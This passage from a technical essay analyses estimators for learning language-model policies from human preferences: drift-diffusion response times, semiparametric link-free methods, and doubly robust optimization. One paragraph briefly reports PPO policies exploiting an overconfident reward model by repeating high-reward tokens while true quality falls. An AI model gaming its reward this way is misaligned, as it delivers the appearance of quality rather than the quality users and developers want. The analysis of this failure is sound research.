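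Write $C=2Z-1$, so that the choice is $+1$ or $-1$, and let $T$ be the decision time. At that moment, the evidence equals the threshold it has reached, so $C=\rho T+B(T)$. The noise averages to zero at the moment of stopping, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[C]=\rho\,\mathbb{E}[T],\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

The model also implies that the probability of picking the first response is $\sigma(2\rho)$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of $2\rho$, so adding decision times does not contradict the usual model of choices. The average decision time is $\tanh(\rho)/\rho$.

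The next table shows how many judgements of one pair an analyst needs to estimate the Bradley-Terry gap with a standard error of 0.2. The last column follows from the large-sample variance that Sawarni and colleagues derive for their estimator, assuming exact times and a correct drift-diffusion model.

| Reward gap | Judges who pick the better response | Judgements needed, choices only | With response times |
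|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 127 | 108 |
| 3 | 95% | 553 | 166 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3,760 | 253 |

Response times are useful when preferences are strong, because the speed of the answers shows how strong they are even if the choices are unanimous. They add little when preferences are weak, because the choices already vary enough to indicate the strength.

### An orthogonal loss for choices and times

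In practice, judges rarely see the same pair many times, so the analyst has to fit a model $\hat t$ of the average decision time for each pair. Minimising the average of $(C-\rho\,\hat t)^2$ would then estimate the drift as $\mathbb{E}[C]/\hat t$, and any error in $\hat t$ would pass straight into the reward. Sawarni and colleagues instead start with a rough reward estimate $\hat\rho$, for example from ordinary preference learning, and minimise

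$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(C-(T-\hat t\,)\hat\rho-\rho\,\hat t\,\big)^2\Big]$$

over $\rho$. Here $\hat\rho$ and $\hat t$ are nuisance functions. For a given pair, let $\rho_0$ be the true drift and $t_0$ the true average time. Since $\mathbb{E}[C]=\rho_0t_0$ and $\mathbb{E}[T]=t_0$, the minimum is at

$$\rho=\frac{\rho_0t_0-(t_0-\hat t\,)\hat\rho}{\hat t}=\rho_0+\frac{(t_0-\hat t\,)(\rho_0-\hat\rho)}{\hat t}.$$

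The remaining error is a product of the two nuisance errors, so the loss is Neyman orthogonal. For example, if the true drift is 1.5, the time model is 20 per cent too high and the rough estimate of the drift is 1.2, the simpler loss gives 1.25 and the orthogonal loss gives 1.45.

For rewards that are linear in known features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the estimator is asymptotically normal with data-splitting or cross-fitting. The result requires the error in $\hat t$ to shrink faster than $n^{-\beta_1}$ with $\beta_1\ge\tfrac14$, and the error in $\hat\rho$ faster than $n^{-\beta_2}$ with $\beta_2\ge\tfrac12-\beta_1$. A time model that converges quickly can therefore compensate for an initial reward model that converges slowly. The analyst can also skip the separate time model and set $\hat t=\tanh(\hat\rho)/\hat\rho$, but the estimator then relies more heavily on the drift-diffusion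 formula.

If that formula is right, a simpler loss is enough. The likelihood of a choice and its time depends on the drift only through $\exp(\rho C-\rho^2T/2)$, so maximum likelihood minimises the average of $\tfrac12\rho^2T-\rho C$. This loss also has its minimum at $\mathbb{E}[C]/\mathbb{E}[T]$ and requires no nuisance functions. For linear rewards, its large-sample variance is never higher than that of the orthogonal loss. Sawarni and colleagues compare their orthogonal loss only with the simpler squared loss and with learning from choices alone.

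*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) directly estimates the ratio of average choice to average response time. It assumes that the ratio is finite and that the class of functions being fitted contains it, but it does not assume a particular model of how people decide. Whether the ratio measures a difference in reward therefore depends on how people actually decide.

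None of these losses fixes the misspecification in DPO. If the three-response policy were trained only on choices and times for the middle and worst responses, it would fit that pair exactly and still rank the best response last.

### Experiments with simulated decisions

Sawarni and colleagues simulated every response time in their experiments. With linear rewards, the error of choice-only learning grew rapidly as rewards became larger, and the orthogonal loss had the smallest error. They obtained similar results when the true rewards were small neural networks.

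In another simulation, the researchers drew 2,000 pairs and varied the height of the thresholds, which represents how cautious people are. As the thresholds rose from 0.5 to 2.5, the mean squared error rose from 13.1 to 20.2 for the loss that used choices alone, from 10.3 to 13.2 for the simpler loss that also used response times, and from 9.3 to 10.1 for a version of the orthogonal loss that works with unknown thresholds. When the researchers turned the rewards into decisions, the two losses that used times led to nearly equal regret, and the simpler one had slightly lower regret at some heights. Most of the practical benefit in that test came from the times rather than from orthogonality.

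The largest test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about half a million images generated from text prompts. An existing scoring model supplied the true rewards, and the drift-diffusion model simulated both choices and response times. The orthogonal loss again had the lowest error and regret. These experiments test the estimator when its model of decisions is true, so they provide no evidence about how people decide.

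### People who differ, and long texts

The identity behind the loss also assumes that judges share the same reward. Suppose 70 per cent of judges prefer response A by 1 and 30 per cent prefer B by 4. B is ahead by 0.5 on average, but judges pick A 51.7 per cent of the time, so Bradley-Terry converges to a gap of 0.07 in A's favour. The ratio of average choice to average time also wrongly favours A, by 0.09, because it weights each person's reward by their average time, and people with weak preferences take longer.

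Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, replace the ratio with an average of $C\,w(T)$. They derive the weight $w(T)$ so that this average equals the mean drift for any mixture of people, even if each anonymous judge makes only one choice. The thresholds must be the same for everyone, but the analyst can estimate them from the fastest answers. In a study of choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, the method performed as well as a version given the true thresholds, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased even with more data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes a related argument for models that infer a new group's rewards from examples in the prompt. It proves that binary labels alone are not enough in general and that response times can supply the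 missing information.

Comparing two long answers takes much more reading than choosing between two payments, and the recorded time includes that reading, which psychologists count as non-decision time. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the text in language tasks, but they state that their loss is only second-order sensitive to errors in it, which the algebra does not support. If each recorded time includes an extra $\epsilon$, the fitted average does too, so $\epsilon$ cancels out of the correction $T-\hat t$ and the estimate becomes $\rho_0t_0/(t_0+\epsilon)$. An extra 0.1 on the model's time scale turns a reward gap of 5 into 4.0 and a gap of 1 into 0.9. The error is largest for strong preferences, which are the reason for using times in the first place.

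For long texts, the error could be far larger than that. If a judge reads for two minutes and then decides in five seconds, a 5 per cent error in the assumed reading time is longer than the decision itself. The method of Echenique and colleagues would have a similar problem, since it gives the fastest answers the most weight. Steady drift is also an implausible assumption for text, where the decisive evidence may be one false statement in the last paragraph. A careful judge who finds it has a strong preference but a long response time, which would indicate near indifference under the model.

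Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. They argue that response times depend on the annotator's speed and the complexity of the task, so the link with preference strength is most reliable within such groups. Their method trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster comparisons in each group. In simulations where groups differed in speed, it matched the accuracy of Bradley-Terry with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Their language-model test measured preference strength by agreement between annotators instead of response times. Echenique and colleagues note that standard alignment datasets do not record response times. To make response times useful for long answers, developers would probably need to log reading time separately, for example by recording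 when each response appears and when the judge reaches its end.

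## Learning a policy without assuming how rewards turn into choices

DPO assumes that the probability of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards, and the drift-diffusion model implies the same link function for choices. The logistic function is convenient, but there is little reason to think that people follow it exactly. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Nathan Kallus also assumes that choices depend on a difference in reward, but he leaves the link function unspecified.

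### What a false link distorts

Suppose judges lean towards whichever response appears first on the screen, by an amount worth 1.5 units of reward, and the log does not record the order. Otherwise they follow a steep logistic curve. Averaging over the two orders gives the link

$$\Phi^*(u)=\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u-1.5)\big)+\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u+1.5)\big).$$

This curve is nearly flat around zero because the lean determines the choice when the rewards are close. People choose the better response 56 per cent of the time when the reward gap is 1, and 94 per cent of the time when it is 2. The logistic link converts these shares into gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, so the second gap looks 11.5 times as large as the first instead of twice as large.

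The error matters when a developer limits how far the policy may move from the anchor. In an example with two equally common prompts, the anchor writes each prompt's two responses equally often, and the reward gaps are 1 and 2. If the KL divergence may average at most 0.2, the best policy writes the better response 72 per cent of the time for the first prompt and 87 per cent for the second. Under the same limit, a policy based on the logistic gaps writes it 55 and 91 per cent of the time, even with unlimited data. This policy uses almost all of the allowed divergence on the second prompt, but it still obtains 92 per cent of the attainable gain in reward, although the link is far from logistic.

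The loss is modest partly because the policy still favours the right response for each prompt. It does so more generally if the rewards are unrestricted and one policy drew both responses independently. At the best Bradley-Terry fit, each response's predicted average win rate against responses from that policy equals its actual average win rate. A response with a higher true reward does better against every other response, so it also gets a higher fitted reward.

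With other choices of pairs, the order can reverse. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have rewards 2, 1.9, 1 and 0, and people compared only A with C, C with D, and B with D. Under the link above, Bradley-Terry shrinks the gaps of 1 between A and C and between C and D to about 0.24 each, but stretches the gap of 1.9 between B and D to 2.39. It therefore puts A only 0.48 above D and ranks B far above A, although A has the higher reward.

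Three responses to one prompt are enough to reveal the false link. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry can represent a set of preferences only if the odds of each choice equal a ratio of two positive numbers, one per response. The odds that A beats C must then equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. If A beats B 56 per cent of the time, and B beats C equally often, A should beat C 62 per cent of the time. Under the link above, A beats C 94 per cent of the time.

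Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, use this kind of disagreement to build a formal test of any chosen link. When every pair among $n$ items has $k$ comparisons, the smallest departure a test can reliably detect shrinks at the rate $(nk)^{-1/2}$. An analyst could apply such a test directly to a leaderboard with 20 models. A typical preference dataset has one pair and one label per prompt, so the analyst would first need a model that relates prompts to one another.

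### How a policy reduces each comparison to one number

Kallus limits the average KL divergence to a budget $\kappa$ instead of fixing the penalty $\beta$. If maximising reward alone would exceed the budget, the best policy $\pi^*$ maximises the same KL-penalised reward as in the derivation of DPO, with the penalty set to the value $\beta^*$ that uses up the budget exactly. For any policy $\pi$, define

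$$h_\pi(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anc}}(y\mid x)},\qquad t_\pi(x,y,y')=h_\pi(x,y)-h_\pi(x,y').$$

For the best policy, the algebra behind DPO gives $r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')=\beta^*\,t_{\pi^*}(x,y,y')$. The preference function is therefore

$$g^*(x,y,y')=\Phi^*\big(\beta^*\,t_{\pi^*}(x,y,y')\big)=\Psi^*\big(t_{\pi^*}(x,y,y')\big).$$

The unknown curve $\Psi^*$ absorbs the unknown number $\beta^*$. If the policy class contains $\pi^*$, one of its policies gives the correct index $t$, and the label depends on the prompt and the two texts only through $t$. Economists call this a single-index model. DPO uses the same index but fixes the curve at $\Psi(t)=\sigma(\beta t)$.

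Economists usually want the coefficients inside the index, such as the weight that commuters give to travel time. *Semiparametric Least Squares (SLS) and Weighted SLS Estimation of Single-Index Models* (Ichimura, 1991) estimates them up to a common multiple, with an error that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. A language model has billions of parameters, and many settings of them produce the same policy, so Kallus estimates the policy rather than its parameters. *Nonparametric and Distribution-Free Estimation of the Binary Threshold Crossing* (Matzkin, 1992) had already shown that a choice model can be identified when neither the utility function nor the noise has a parametric form.

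### What the comparisons identify

When the link is unrestricted, the comparisons identify the index only up to a positive multiple, because doubling the index and making the link half as steep gives the same choice probabilities. This is enough to find the best policy at a fixed budget. Given a learned $h$, the developer forms policies proportional to $\pi_{\text{anc}}\,e^{h/\beta}$ and adjusts $\beta$ until the average divergence equals $\kappa$. Doubling $h$ also doubles the required $\beta$, so the policy stays the same.

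This adjustment needs prompts but no labels. With $m$ held-out prompts, the error it adds shrinks like $m^{-1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the adjusted policy is harder, because the formula applies to whole responses and a language model generates one token at a time. Kallus therefore mixes the anchor's and the trained model's scores for each next token, which is a good approximation when the trained model stays close to the anchor.

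Rescaling the index is harmless, but an unrestricted link could also mask a nonlinear change in it. In the example with two prompts, the labels show win rates of 56 and 94 per cent. Gaps of 1 and 2 fit those rates with one increasing curve, and gaps of 1 and 10 fit them with another. If every prompt had only two possible responses, no amount of data would determine how to divide the divergence budget.

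A third response settles it because gaps add. If A beats B and B beats C 56 per cent of the time, both gaps are equal, and the gap between A and C is twice as large. A win rate of 94 per cent for A over C then belongs to a gap exactly twice the gap that gives 56 per cent. In general, suppose $m$ is an increasing function that turns one candidate index into another that fits equally well. For any three responses,

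$$m(u)+m(v)=m(u+v),$$

where $u$ is the index for the first pair and $v$ the index for the second. If the responses vary enough for $u$ and $v$ to cover a range of values, including small values of $v$, the only increasing solution is a straight line through zero. With two responses, the argument shows only that $m(-u)=-m(u)$.

The condition requires that, for at least some prompts, the source can produce three different responses and pair them in every combination. The log does not need to contain three responses for each prompt. A dataset with one fixed good answer and one fixed bad answer per prompt would fail the condition.

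Kallus also proves that a small error in the index implies a small error in the policy, if log-ratios are bounded and coverage is adequate. The theorem weights errors by the anchor's probability for each response, and by that measure any two policies over long texts would look close. But the proof also bounds the unweighted sum of differences in probability, so the result is still meaningful for language models.

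### Profiling the link

The simplest approach is to fit the best link for each candidate policy. For a given $\pi$, profiled semiparametric preference optimization (PSPO) computes the index of every record, finds the nondecreasing curve that gives the labels the highest likelihood, and scores the policy by that likelihood. *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model* (Cosslett, 1983) introduced this idea for ordinary choice models and proved that the method recovers both the coefficients and the noise distribution as data accumulates.

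An algorithm can fit the curve quickly by sorting the records by index and averaging neighbouring values wherever the fitted probability would otherwise decrease. If the sorted labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, ½, ½, 1, 1.

PSPO requires no separate nuisance estimate, and Kallus proves that its policy converges to the best one if the index has a continuous distribution and the policy class is not too complex. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so a developer can't use it to work out how many comparisons are enough. The fitted curve is also a step function, so a small change in the policy can leave the likelihood unchanged or change it abruptly, which makes gradient-based training work poorly. In practice, Kallus holds the curve fixed for several training steps before refitting it, and also smooths it for language models.

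### Making link errors second-order

Orthogonalized semiparametric preference optimization (OSPO) replaces the best-fitting increasing curve with an estimate of

$$g_\pi(u)=P\big(Z=1\mid t_\pi=u\big),$$

the rate at which the first response wins among records whose index under $\pi$ is $u$. This is a nuisance function of one variable, and an analyst can estimate it by averaging the labels of records with a similar index. OSPO plugs the estimate into the likelihood and looks for the policy with the highest value. At the best policy, $g_\pi$ is the true link. For other policies it is some other curve, which may not even be increasing.

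Write $\dot t$ for the change in a record's index when one policy parameter changes. At the true policy, the predicted probability changes by

$$\Psi^{*\prime}(t)\,\big\{\dot t-\mathbb{E}[\dot t\mid t]\big\}.$$

The subtraction appears because $g_\pi$ changes with the policy. The expression in braces averages to zero among records with the same index. An error in the fitted link depends only on the index, so its first-order effect cancels within each group, a property called Neyman orthogonality.

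The guarantee is an upper bound on $\rho$, the root-mean-square distance between the learned $h$ and the best one after the most favourable rescaling and shift for each prompt. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and enough data,

$$\rho\le C\,\big\{(1+\Gamma)\,E_n+\zeta\,(\Gamma+\zeta)\big\},\qquad\text{where}\quad E_n=\varrho_n+\sqrt{\tfrac1n\log\tfrac1\delta}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the largest error in the fitted link over all candidate policies, and $\Gamma$ measures how fast that error changes as the index moves away from the true index. The term $\varrho_n$ reflects how hard the policy class is to search. It depends on a complexity exponent $p$, defined so that the logarithm of the number of indices needed to approximate the whole class within $\epsilon$ grows like $\epsilon^{-p}$. Classes with few effective parameters have $p=0$ and $\varrho_n$ near $n^{-1/2}$. For $p$ between 0 and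 2, $\varrho_n=n^{-1/(2+p)}$.

The link terms $\zeta(\Gamma+\zeta)$ depend on smoothness. If $g_\pi$ has $s$ derivatives, counting fractions, and the analyst fits it by local polynomial regression on about $n$ separate records, they shrink roughly like

$$n^{-(2s-1)/(2s+1)}.$$

With $s=1$ this is $n^{-1/3}$, which dominates the bound when $p$ is below 1. Once $s$ exceeds 3/2, the link terms shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$ and become negligible for every policy class the theorem covers. The unknown curve of one variable then doesn't slow the rate, although it may still increase the constant.

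Klein and Spady (1993) developed the original econometric version in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*. Their estimator reaches the efficiency bound for models with an unspecified link function, and in their simulations it was only modestly less precise than maximum likelihood with the correct link. *Indirect Estimation of Semiparametric Binary Choice Models* (2014) describes the estimator as theoretically appealing but difficult to implement.

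OSPO has the same difficulty, because each policy update changes every index and makes the fitted link outdated. For language models, Kallus estimates the link from a buffer of recent index values without recomputing them. OSPO also cannot distinguish an index from its negative, because a decreasing curve fits the negative equally well. The developer must check afterwards that the index is positively correlated with the labels. If this check is wrong, tuning moves the policy towards the responses people like least.

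A simpler variant would train a rough policy, estimate the link once, and then run something like DPO with the estimated link. Kallus suggests this as future work, since nobody has yet shown that the rough policy would converge quickly enough.

### Ranking pairs of pairs

A third learner, ranking semiparametric preference optimization (RSPO), avoids estimating the link. If the link is increasing, a record in which the first response won should tend to have a higher index than one in which it lost. RSPO pairs records of each kind and maximises how often the policy gives the higher index to the record in which the first response won. Aaron Han proposed this criterion for choice models in 1987.

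The usual measure of a reward model's accuracy compares the two responses within a record, so it tests only whether the index is above or below zero. In the example with two prompts, a model would get a perfect score for favouring the more popular response to each prompt, whatever the sizes of the gaps. Comparing one record with another also tests whether the gap is larger for the 94 per cent preference. With many records, these comparisons test the index over its whole range.

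RSPO has a guaranteed rate even though it has no nuisance function. The next table compares the guarantees, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last column uses Kallus's assumption that the indices have bounded densities, which lets us compare OSPO's and RSPO's different measures of complexity.

| Learner | Treatment of the link | Error at $p=0$ | Error at $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPO | best increasing curve for each policy | converges, no rate | converges, no rate |
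| OSPO | regression of labels on the index | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ |
| RSPO | none needed | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/12}$ |

An exponent of 2 corresponds, for example, to functions of four inputs with two derivatives. Halving the bound then takes 16 times as many comparisons for OSPO and 4,096 times as many for RSPO. These are upper bounds, so RSPO may do better than its proof guarantees. Even with few parameters, though, Han's estimator generally has a larger variance than Klein and Spady's.

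RSPO's exact objective counts correct orderings, so it provides no gradient to follow. Kallus replaces the count with a logistic loss. Let $s_i$ be the index of record $i$, arranged with the preferred response first. The practical version minimises the average over pairs of records of

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)}\big),$$

whereas DPO minimises the average of $\log(1+e^{-s_i})$. The change takes little extra code, because every batch of $B$ records supplies $B^2$ terms. However, the theorem covers the exact count and not this replacement. General results on such losses connect the two, but in the worst case an excess loss of $\epsilon$ allows an index error of the order of $\epsilon^{1/4}$. An excess of 0.0001 could then leave an error of about 0.1, ignoring constants.

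### Two experiments with simulated choices

Kallus first tested the learners on synthetic prompts, each a list of 20 random numbers, with ten possible responses per prompt. A small neural network defined the true rewards, and the learners used networks of the same shape, so the policy class contained the best policy. There were 1,000 runs of 1,000 comparisons each. The links came from the family above, with shifts ranging from 0 to 1.5. A shift of 0 gives the logistic link.

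At a KL budget of 0.2, all the methods did well under the logistic link. As the shift grew, DPO's reward fell. The practical version of RSPO was robust to small shifts, but its reward then fell too, as one might expect from its logistic loss. PSPO's reward stayed roughly level but was lower, probably because its objective is hard to optimise. OSPO did best at every shift.

OSPO's lead under the logistic link needs another explanation, because maximum likelihood with the right link should be at least as precise in large samples. Klein and Spady's simulations are consistent with this. The lead probably comes from training details, such as OSPO's short warm start with DPO followed by further optimisation. These details may also explain part of its lead at larger shifts.

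An uninformative link also has a different effect from a false one. At a shift of 1.5, the link's slope at zero is about 0.01, compared with 1 under the logistic version, so one comparison between nearly equal responses carries about ten thousand times less information about the gap between them. No learner can recover that information, and Kallus attributes PSPO's slight decline to its loss.

The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The model wrote two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters scored them in place of people, and Kallus drew labels from those scores using shifted links. At a KL budget of 0.5, the methods performed similarly under the logistic link. DPO deteriorated more than the alternatives as the shift grew. Among the alternatives, the practical version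 of RSPO was the most stable, and OSPO and PSPO were noisy.

This is thin evidence about language models. The experiment had four replications, and each evaluation used 64 prompts from the same collection as the training data. Training lasted 100 steps with four comparisons each, so the policy updates used at most 400 of the 5,000 comparisons. The link was also gentler than in the synthetic test for the same shift. At a shift of 1.5, raising the reward gap from 1 to 2 multiplies the log-odds by 2.2 here, compared with 11.5 there.

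Both experiments constructed their labels to follow a single link function. The results show that the learners can work under a false logistic assumption when the rest of the model is right. Neither experiment measured how far human choices depart from the logistic curve.

### What a free link still assumes

The model still assumes that responses have rewards, so it rules out cycles. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses in which the log-odds favour one pair over the other on average, but the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the favoured pair the lower average reward. The paper attributes this to the logistic link, but the example also contains a cycle, in which response c beats b 64 per cent of the time, b beats d 98 per cent of the time, and d beats c 94 per cent of the time. No increasing link can reproduce this cycle, so leaving the link unspecified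 would not repair the fit. Xu and colleagues' estimator of total preference does not require rewards, so it could still handle such a case.

The policy class must also contain the best policy at the chosen budget. If it does not, the label still depends on a single true index, but no available policy produces that index. Each of the three learners then converges to its own pseudo-true policy, and these policies may differ. Leaving the link free does not help the one-parameter policy in Gopalan and colleagues' example, because no value of that parameter ranks the three responses correctly.

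The anchor is easier to handle, because the developer chooses it and can usually compute its probabilities. The learners never divide by the source's probabilities, so they also work when the source is unknown. But the log must include the kinds of pairs that the anchor would generate. This holds automatically when each pair is two independent draws from the anchor, but may fail for public data from another model.

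Using a single link for all prompts and judges is a strong assumption. It still holds if judges share the same rewards but differ in carelessness, as long as developers assign them at random, because the average of their links is itself a link. It can fail if judges want different things or if noise varies with the prompt. Suppose two prompts each have a reward gap of 1, but judges pick the better response 90 per cent of the time on a factual question and 60 per cent of the time on a poem. A model with one link estimates a smaller gap for the poem and moves the policy less on poems than it should.

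### When the noise varies with the prompt

A weaker assumption allows the noise to vary across prompts and requires only that the response with the higher reward win more than half the time. Manski (1985), in *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response*, studied the corresponding estimator, called maximum score, which chooses the index whose sign most often agrees with the labels.

For a linear index, meaning a weighted sum of known features such as length and factual accuracy, maximum score can recover the weights up to a common multiple, but at a slower rate than usual. Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, notes that the error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ and that its limiting distribution is too poorly understood to give confidence intervals. At this rate, halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Horowitz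 smooths the step in the objective, which improves the rate to $n^{-s/(2s+1)}$ when the choice probabilities are smooth enough. With $s=2$, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data.

If the features have a limited range, the data may not determine the weights of even a linear index. Blevins (2015) shows how to estimate the set of all weights compatible with the data. With at least one continuous feature, the estimated set approaches the true set at essentially the $n^{-1/3}$ rate.

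Maximum score loses much more information when the index is flexible, because doubling every reward gap for one prompt and halving every gap for another does not change the sign of any comparison. It can still recover the order of the responses to each prompt, and therefore the best one, but not how to divide a divergence budget among prompts. The resulting policy is optimal for some reward that ranks the responses to each prompt in the same order as the true reward, but it may not be optimal for the true reward.

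Replacing the step function in the maximum-score objective with a logistic loss gives the DPO objective. A developer who does not believe the Bradley-Terry model can therefore regard DPO as an approximate way of matching the labels' signs, without making any claim about the size of the reward gaps.

### Getting more information from new comparisons

Analysts who can design the comparisons have other ways to handle an unknown link. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, give each item $i$ a merit $\theta_i$ and let the chance that $i$ beats $j$ be

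$$F\big(\theta_i-\theta_j+X_0+\eta^\top W\big),$$

where $F$ is unknown, $W$ contains features of the comparison, and $X_0$ is a continuous variable whose effect defines the unit of measurement. Economists call $X_0$ a special regressor. It must vary so widely that it can overturn any difference in merit, features and noise combined. If $L$ is 1 when $i$ wins and $f$ is the density of $X_0$ given $W$, then

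$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L-\mathbf 1\{X_0>0\}}{f(X_0\mid W)}\,\middle|\,W\right]=\theta_i-\theta_j+\eta^\top W.$$

Raising the merit of $i$ by one unit shifts its winning curve by one unit of $X_0$, and the weighted average measures the area of that shift. This area does not depend on the shape of $F$, so the remaining estimation needs only ordinary least squares.

Song and colleagues prove that the estimates are asymptotically normal as the number of items grows, even with one comparison per pair. In a simulation with 101 items and 5,050 comparisons, 95 per cent intervals contained the true merits 95 to 97 per cent of the time. The estimates were still imprecise, with standard deviations of about 0.28 when the merits spanned 0.92.

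The paper illustrates the method on basketball results. Preference datasets for language models have no obvious special regressor. Researchers could create one by attaching a random payment to each choice, but the payment would sometimes have to be large enough to make a judge pick the worse response. This would mean paying people to give answers they don't believe.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) makes a small random change to the policy, samples batches of responses from the old and new versions, and has judges choose the better batch. If the majority prefers the new batch, the policy moves in the direction of the change; otherwise it moves the opposite way. The update uses only the sign of the difference, so the link can be any smooth, symmetric, increasing curve with a positive slope at zero.

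The method cannot use an existing log because every step requires judgements of responses from the current policy. Judges must also compare whole batches by their average quality, and small batches may not show which policy is better. The bound on the method's error grows with the square root of the number of parameters, a factor of about 24,000 for a model the size of Qwen3-0.6B.

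## Choosing a policy with a doubly robust objective

A developer with only an existing log can still choose a policy by estimating the total preference for many candidates and keeping the one with the highest estimate. Xu and colleagues apply this idea in a training method that maximises their doubly robust estimate. Unlike the learners with a free link function, this method does not assume that responses have rewards.

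### Why choosing is harder than estimating

Suppose 100 policies are exactly as good as the reference policy, so each has a total preference of 0.5. Their estimates are unbiased, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.01. The highest of the 100 estimates will still be about 0.525, and with a million such policies it would be about 0.549. A developer who picks the policy with the highest estimate gains nothing but believes it is better than the reference. To choose reliably, the developer needs the largest error across all the candidates to be small, not just the typical error.

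Errors in the fitted models cause a similar problem. In the A/B example with both models wrong and fitted probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), a policy that writes each response half the time has a doubly robust estimate of 0.642 and a true value of 0.56. A policy that always writes B has an estimate of 0.82 and a true value of 0.66, so the error is about twice as large. The search selects this policy because its estimate is the highest. This does no harm here because B is the better response, but the search would also select a bad response if its estimate were inflated enough.

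Xu and colleagues saw this happen with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for the second step of the two-step route. When the reward model had trained for too long and become overconfident, the policy learned to repeat high-reward tokens, so Xu and colleagues used the reward model from the first pass through the data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the fitted reward keeps rising during training while quality, as measured by a stronger reward model, peaks and then falls.

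### The objective and the training procedure

Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) looks for

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big\{\hat p_{\text{DR}}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big\},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies the model can represent. The fitted reference policy supplies the importance ratios and also serves as the anchor.

At each training step, the current policy generates two or three new responses to a logged prompt. The preference model $\hat g$ predicts how often each would beat a logged response, and the update raises the log-probability of each new response in proportion to that prediction. This part of the update follows the direct estimator.

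The correction acts on the logged responses. Suppose $\hat g$ gives the first response a 70 per cent chance of winning and the judge picks it. The residual is 0.3, so the update raises the log-probability of the first response with weight $0.3\,\hat w(Y^{(1)})$ and lowers that of the second with weight $0.3\,\hat w(Y^{(2)})$. If the judge picks the second response instead, the residual is −0.7, so both changes reverse direction and 0.7 replaces 0.3 in the weights. Over many records, these changes cancel except where $\hat g$ is wrong, where they accumulate.

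Two details of the implementation depart from the objective. Xu and colleagues clip the importance ratios to between 0.04 and 2.5, which limits the noise but leaves part of the preference model's error uncorrected. They also estimate the KL penalty by averaging $q-1-\log q$ over the new responses, where $q=\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. The average is correct, but its gradient is not the gradient of the penalty in the objective. With the sampled responses held fixed, the gradient is $(1-q)\nabla\log\pi$, and its expected value is

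$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

The printed loss swaps the two policies in the objective's divergence penalty. The two versions are almost equal when the learned policy is close to the anchor. Further away, the objective's penalty mainly discourages responses that the anchor rarely produces, while the printed loss's penalty mainly discourages dropping responses that the anchor often produces. The objective's version gives more protection against a preference model that is wrong about unfamiliar text.

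### The regret bound without Bradley-Terry

Let $\pi^\circ$ be the policy in $\Pi$ with the highest total preference. The regret of $\hat\pi$ is $p^*(\pi^\circ)-p^*(\hat\pi)$. Since $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised estimate, $\pi^\circ$ can be ahead in truth only if the estimates are wrong or the penalty held it back:

$$p^*(\pi^\circ)-p^*(\hat\pi)\le 2\,\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|\hat p_{\text{DR}}(\pi)-p^*(\pi)\big|+\beta\times(\text{difference in KL}).$$

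Xu and colleagues bound the largest error over the whole class and obtain

$$O\Big(\beta+\sqrt{\tfrac{v}{n}}+\tfrac{v}{n}+\|\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1\|\;\|\hat g-g^*\|\Big).$$

Here $v$ is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) index, which measures how flexible the policy class is. The last term is the product of the two models' errors. If either model is right and $\beta$ shrinks to zero as data accumulates, the regret goes to zero, even if human choices don't follow Bradley-Terry.

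The target still depends on the opponent. Suppose the reference policy nearly always writes response C, and people prefer A to C 90 per cent of the time, B to C 60 per cent of the time, and B to A 80 per cent of the time. DRPO would correctly choose A although most people would rather have B, a conflict that can't arise under Bradley-Terry.

### Three bounds under Bradley-Terry

If Bradley-Terry holds, the three methods can be compared by how much expected reward they lose relative to the best policy. Write $a$ for the error in the reference policy and $b$ for the error in the reward model. Apart from constants and the smaller $v/n$ term, Xu and colleagues prove these upper bounds:

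| Method | Upper bound on the lost reward |
|---|---|
| DRPO | $\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+ab$ |
| PPO with a fitted reward | $\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+b$ |
| DPO | $e^{-c/\beta}+\beta^{-1}\sqrt{v/n}+a$ |

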